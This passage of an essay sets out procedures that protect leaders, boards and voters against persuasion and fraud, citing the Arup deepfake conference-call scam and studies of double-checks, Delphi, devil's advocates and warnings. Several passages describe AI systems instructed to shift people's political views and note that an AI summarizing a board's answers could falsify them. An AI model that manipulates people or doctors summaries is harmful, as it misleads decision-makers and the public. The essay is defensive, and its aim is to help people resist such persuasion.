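The criminals had made the video in advance from public recordings. *LCQ9*, the Hong Kong government's written reply to a legislator, says the employee and the fake officer never really interacted. The officer gave instructions, ended the meeting on a pretext and continued by instant message. Police told Kong, in *‘Everyone looked real’*, that victims of earlier frauds had faced one fake person in a one-to-one call. Here the employee seemed to have at least four colleagues who had heard the same order and saw nothing wrong with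 it, and their apparent agreement took the place of a check.

Confirming unusual requests through a second channel addresses this weakness. Before acting, the employee contacts the supposed sender another way, for example by calling a number from the company directory. The employee has to choose the channel, because the fraudsters also used WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls, according to The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million*. Comparing those channels would have shown no conflict. A call to London before the first transfer would probably have prevented the whole loss. If the transfers were equal in size, a call after the first would have limited the loss to about $1.7 million.

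Asking a question that only the real person could answer can also expose an impersonator. In July 2024, an executive at the carmaker Ferrari received messages and calls from someone imitating its chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO* describes how the executive asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. Hong Kong police also advised people to watch for distortions after asking a caller to turn their head. That test will become less useful as fakes improve, but calling the person on a known number will still work.

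Calling to confirm a request takes only minutes, but it can be socially awkward. A police officer told The Standard that fraudsters pose as supervisors because subordinates generally don't interrupt them. A rule that everyone must confirm large requests, including those from the mayor, makes the call routine, so it doesn't come across as an accusation.

Confirming a speaker's identity is practical for a leader or a board, but voters can't phone every supposed neighbour who praises a contract. Confirmation also establishes only who is speaking, so a real lobbyist promoting a bad contract would pass.

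### When the second approver assumes the first has checked

Two-person approval forces a persuader to persuade both people. If the chance of persuading each approver is 30% (q = 0.30), adding a second independent approver cuts the persuader's chance of success from 30% to 9%. But two Arup employees who had watched the same fake call would not have been independent approvers, and police said the fraudsters had told other staff to attend the meeting too.

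Hospitals have long required two nurses to check certain medicines. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of those doses, and nurses nearly always did one. But only 1% of these checks were independent. In 92.5%, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, and these checks did not detectably reduce errors compared with a check by one nurse.

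When nurses chose to double-check a dose even though no rule required it, the odds of an error were 29% lower. Careful nurses may have made that choice more often, so the check itself may not explain the whole difference. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study based on observation and interviews in children's wards, helps explain why mandatory checks can achieve so little. Nurses lacked the time and colleagues for a full second check, and some thought it pointless when the dose had not changed for three shifts.

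Hiding the first person's result can help maintain the second person's effort. In two experiments reported in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), participants searched images resembling mammograms for a hidden letter. Second inspectors who could not see the first inspector's marks worked no less hard than people working alone. Those who could see marks from a reliable colleague spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for first inspectors. Even so, the pairs' combined results were better than those of people working alone. In the final part of the second experiment, pairs found 67% of the targets and individuals found 36%.

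Cymek's participants had only one task. In earlier experiments she describes, people who were also handling other work cut back much more when they could see a colleague's results. Busy officials are more like the people in those experiments. Suppose the second approver of the parking contract reads it independently one time in ten and otherwise just signs. At q = 0.30, the company succeeds 28% of the time, barely less than the 30% with one approver. If the first approver also relaxed and became 40% likely to give in, the company would succeed 37% of the time, more often than with a single approver. But Cymek found no sign that first inspectors relaxed. They may even have tried harder because they knew a colleague would see their work.

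The second approver should therefore start from the original contract and reach a conclusion before seeing the first approver's. A mayor needs a countersignature from somebody the mayor can't easily dismiss, such as an independently appointed auditor. An electorate has no close equivalent, although a city could require both a council vote and a referendum.

### Private judgments before discussion

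On a board, a persuaded chair can sway everyone who speaks afterwards. The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed during the Cold War, limits this influence. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, describes its main features. Members give their opinions separately, usually in a questionnaire. An organizer then reports the results without names, often as a statistical summary, and members may revise their answers over several rounds. The group's final opinion is a statistic, such as the median.

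Suppose again that the chair expects the contract to save $3 million a year, while the other four members each expect it to lose $1 million. The median is a loss of $1 million, so the chair's error doesn't change it. The other four also learn that most of their colleagues share their doubts before the chair can change their minds.

Rowe and Wright reviewed experiments on Delphi in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999). Delphi groups did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. They also did better than a simple combination of separate opinions in twelve studies, worse in two and equally well in two. But Delphi did not consistently beat other structured procedures, and the laboratory versions differed considerably from the original method. These results partly answer *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), which called the technique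 unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. They do not show that Delphi resists a deliberate persuader.

Whoever reports the results is a new target for manipulation. *The statistical manipulation of Delphi statements* describes experiments in which false summaries of the group's answers steered panels of officers towards a chosen value, and extra rounds made this more successful. An AI system that collected and summarized a board's answers could do the same. Members can guard against this by having the organizer publish every answer without names, then checking that their own appears and recalculating the median.

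Private judgments don't help if everyone has already read the same misleading brochure. Revealing them too early can also do harm. Groups were less likely to solve problems that required pooling what each member knew ("hidden profiles") when they exchanged preferences before facts. A board could have each member record a judgment and the reasons for it, circulate only the reasons, and reveal the judgments after members have discussed the facts.

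For a lone leader, the most useful version is to have advisers submit written recommendations before they know what the leader thinks, so they can't just repeat the leader's view. In an election, the secret ballot keeps votes private, but voters form their opinions in public for months beforehand. The full method, with its several rounds of questionnaires, takes days or weeks, so it is unsuitable for a crisis.

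### Assigned critics and sincere ones

A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against the option a group prefers, and so can raise doubts without seeming disloyal. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of experiments found that people made better decisions with a critique from a devil's advocate than with an expert's recommendation alone.

Sincere dissent appears to work better than assigned dissent. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared people who really disagreed with their group to people who were assigned to disagree. The sincere dissenters prompted the others to produce more and better solutions. In a related experiment, an assigned advocate seemed to make people think of further arguments for what they already believed. Listeners can easily discount a colleague who was assigned to disagree, and a board may wrongly feel that it has considered the other side.

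A chair can give the critic's role to the member who privately judged the contract least favourably. The chair can't make anyone disagree sincerely, but this member has real reasons to offer and is less likely to go easy on the contract.

An AI system can also challenge a group, as GPT-5 did in the hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues when members agreed quickly without exploring other options. Groups chose better with its help, but it also summarized the discussion and nudged quiet members, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the challenges contributed. Participants preferred a system that wrote to the whole group, and some of those who got private messages disliked that members received different ones. Their objection was reasonable, since a persuader can gain by telling members different things.

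AI critics may be most useful to people who are afraid to speak up. A junior participant in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) said that with an AI devil's advocate, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". But participants saw only a subtle effect on the decisions, and one doubted that it was worth the mental effort. An AI critic also gives a persuader another target. If the company could get it to raise only weak objections, the contract would look stronger than it would with no critic.

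A leader can assign a staff member to prepare the case against every major proposal. For referendums, some governments, including California's, send voters a guide with arguments on both sides, although voters have to choose to read it.

### Waiting before signing

A waiting period delays a decision or lets people cancel it for a limited time. It protects against pressure to act quickly, which the Arup fraudsters used when they ended the call in a hurry. It also lets persuasion fade, since most of a conversation's effect is gone after a month.

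But a persuader can use the same month to try again, so waiting helps most if the company can't lobby during that time or if its opponents get an equal hearing. A ban on campaigning the day before a vote probably does little against AI persuasion, because the effects last for weeks.

A right to cancel a decision afterwards is weaker than a delay beforehand, because it works only if someone uses it. American buyers have three days to cancel many door-to-door sales, but the legal scholar Jeff Sovern surveyed sellers and found that customers rarely did. A mayor who has just announced a contract is even less inclined to cancel it.

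Delaying a good proposal postpones its benefits. Suppose three in four contracts would save the city $1 million a month, and the fourth would lose $20 million before the city got out of it. A one-month wait would cost an average of $0.75 million per contract in lost savings, so it would save money overall if it stopped more than 15% of the bad contracts. The case for waiting is much stronger for a decision such as demolishing the tram depot, which is irreversible and not urgent. During an attack or a flood, even a day may be too long to wait.

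### Different AI systems, or none

Members who all rely on one AI system could instead use systems from different companies. But Kohli found an average correlation of 0.39 between models' errors, so three models count as only about 1.7 independent judges.

Having some members work without AI could make the board's votes more independent. At q = 0.30, the company wins 30% of the time if three of the five board members follow one chatbot, and 22% of the time if only two follow it and the other three form their own views. But members without AI may understand less of a 300-page contract. If each of those three had a 40% chance of giving in, the company would win 28% of the time, almost as often as when three members follow the chatbot.

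In a less demanding compromise, everyone uses AI, but at least one member reads the original contract and writes down its main risks before opening any summary. A mayor could similarly ask one staff member to work with AI and another to work without it. Nobody can assign sources to an electorate, so the remedy for elections depends on voters having several AI providers and news outlets to choose from. These are still proposals, since no experiment appears to have tested whether mixing AI tools protects a board from a persuader.

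### Warnings, labels and logs

Brief warnings have the best experimental support of any procedure aimed directly at AI persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Reed Orchinik and David Rand had 3,208 Americans talk with an AI system instructed to change their political views. Some first read a warning that such systems can sound confident, can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue.

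The warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48.1%, with a plausible range of 37 to 60%. Without a warning, views moved by about 8.4 points on average. The warning reduced the change by 1.8 points in the larger experiment, on housing policy, and by 3.2 points in the other, on 15 political questions, though the second reduction narrowly missed statistical significance. Telling people which side the AI would argue added almost nothing to the general warning. Trust in AI as a whole did not fall significantly, so people seem to have become more careful in that conversation without rejecting the technology.

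A label that only identifies a system as AI does not have this effect. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested 1,500 British adults in the week before a European Union rule began requiring chatbots to identify themselves as AI.

| What participants were told | Average shift towards the chatbot's side |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 points |
| That the content was AI-generated | 13.1 points |
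| The same, plus the chatbot's goal and instructions | 6.3 points |

People learned little from the label, since at least 98% in every group realized they had talked to an AI. Learning the chatbot's purpose made them argue back more and support stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. But a dishonest campaign can lie about its purpose, so a general warning has the considerable advantage of not needing the persuader's cooperation.

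Warnings may work better on some subjects than on others. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI system argued people out of conspiracy theories, and warning them that it would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. Ideally, warnings would weaken misleading arguments without weakening accurate corrections. These results are compatible with warnings working that way, but the experiments differed in too many ways to show that they do.

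The same warning could protect a board much more than a mayor. If it halved each person's chance of giving in, from 30% to 15%, the mayor's risk would halve, but the risk for a five-member board would fall from 16% to about 3%, because the company would still have to persuade three members. But halving a change in opinion may not halve the chance of a wrong vote, and the experiments measured opinions straight after a single conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that people may get used to these warnings.

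The effects of practice may last longer than those of a notice. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) argues that people need to experience AI failures, not just read about them. It draws on inoculation theory, which holds that exposure to weakened forms of manipulation builds resistance to later attempts. One campaign showed 90-second inoculation videos to about 5.4 million YouTube users, so the approach can reach an electorate. But training is not reliably effective. In the phishing study by Ho and colleagues, the failure rate of trained employees was only 1.7% lower than that of untrained ones.

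Unlike warnings, logs address people's tendency to forget or never notice how much an AI system influenced them. If officials keep their questions and the answers, an auditor can see whether all five members used the same chatbot, or whether the mayor asked only for arguments in favour. A shared file of everything the company sends to members would also expose attempts to tell them different things. Nobody seems to have measured whether logging improves decisions. Logging could drive officials to use private phones, and a stolen log would show a persuader what a leader is unsure about. Logging voters' conversations would be an unacceptable intrusion.

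### Checking who sent a comment

Identity checks make it harder for a persuader to pose as many different people. A city might require commenters to confirm an email address, which would stop careless use of real people's names but not comments from invented people with working email accounts. Checking names against a list of residents would stop more fake comments but require more effort from real commenters.

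Identity checks can easily remove more real people than fake ones. When the South Coast air district contacted 172 people listed as commenters, only five replied. If the district had counted only comments whose senders answered, about 600 of the 20,000 would have remained at that response rate. Checking identity when people submit comments would lose fewer of them, but it would still deter tenants who fear their landlord, employees who fear their employer, and residents without the right documents.

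Suppose a city receives 1,000 genuine comments and 1,000 fake ones, and its check blocks 90% of the fakes and 30% of the genuine comments. The genuine share rises from 50% to 88%, but the check also excludes 300 residents. If most of them are poor or recent immigrants, the remaining comments could misrepresent the city's views even though most are genuine.

Officials could instead read comments for facts and arguments, which are useful whoever sends them, and measure opinion by surveying a random sample of residents rather than by counting comments. A sample of 400 gives a margin of error of about five percentage points. A persuader can't add invented residents to the sample if the city draws the names and contacts people itself. Surveys cost money, and people who feel strongly may resent counting no more than a neighbour who has barely thought about the issue.

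### Obstruction and blame

Using every available procedure would not be the safest choice, because each one can also block good decisions. If a contract must pass five separate steps, and each wrongly stops 10% of the good contracts that reach it, only 59% of good contracts get through. A persuader who wants nothing to happen also gets five chances to cause a refusal or delay. The company could even use the city's safeguards to keep a bad contract in force, for instance by demanding another review before the vote to cancel it. A city can reduce this risk by requiring more approvals to sign a long contract than to end one, if it can manage without the contract.

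More steps also make it less clear who is responsible. *Making better decisions in groups*, a review of research on group decisions, notes that people put in less effort when they think nobody can identify their contribution or that the group doesn't need it. When five people sign a contract, each can come to believe both. Each signatory should record what they personally examined, such as the penalty clause or the traffic forecast, so that others can see which parts nobody has checked.

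Any set of procedures also needs an exception for emergencies, which gives a persuader an incentive to claim there is an emergency. A city could let the mayor act alone on an urgent matter, with the decision lapsing after thirty days unless the board confirms it. That limit would come too late for a demolition or a transfer of money abroad, so the mayor would still have to make at least one phone call before ordering either.
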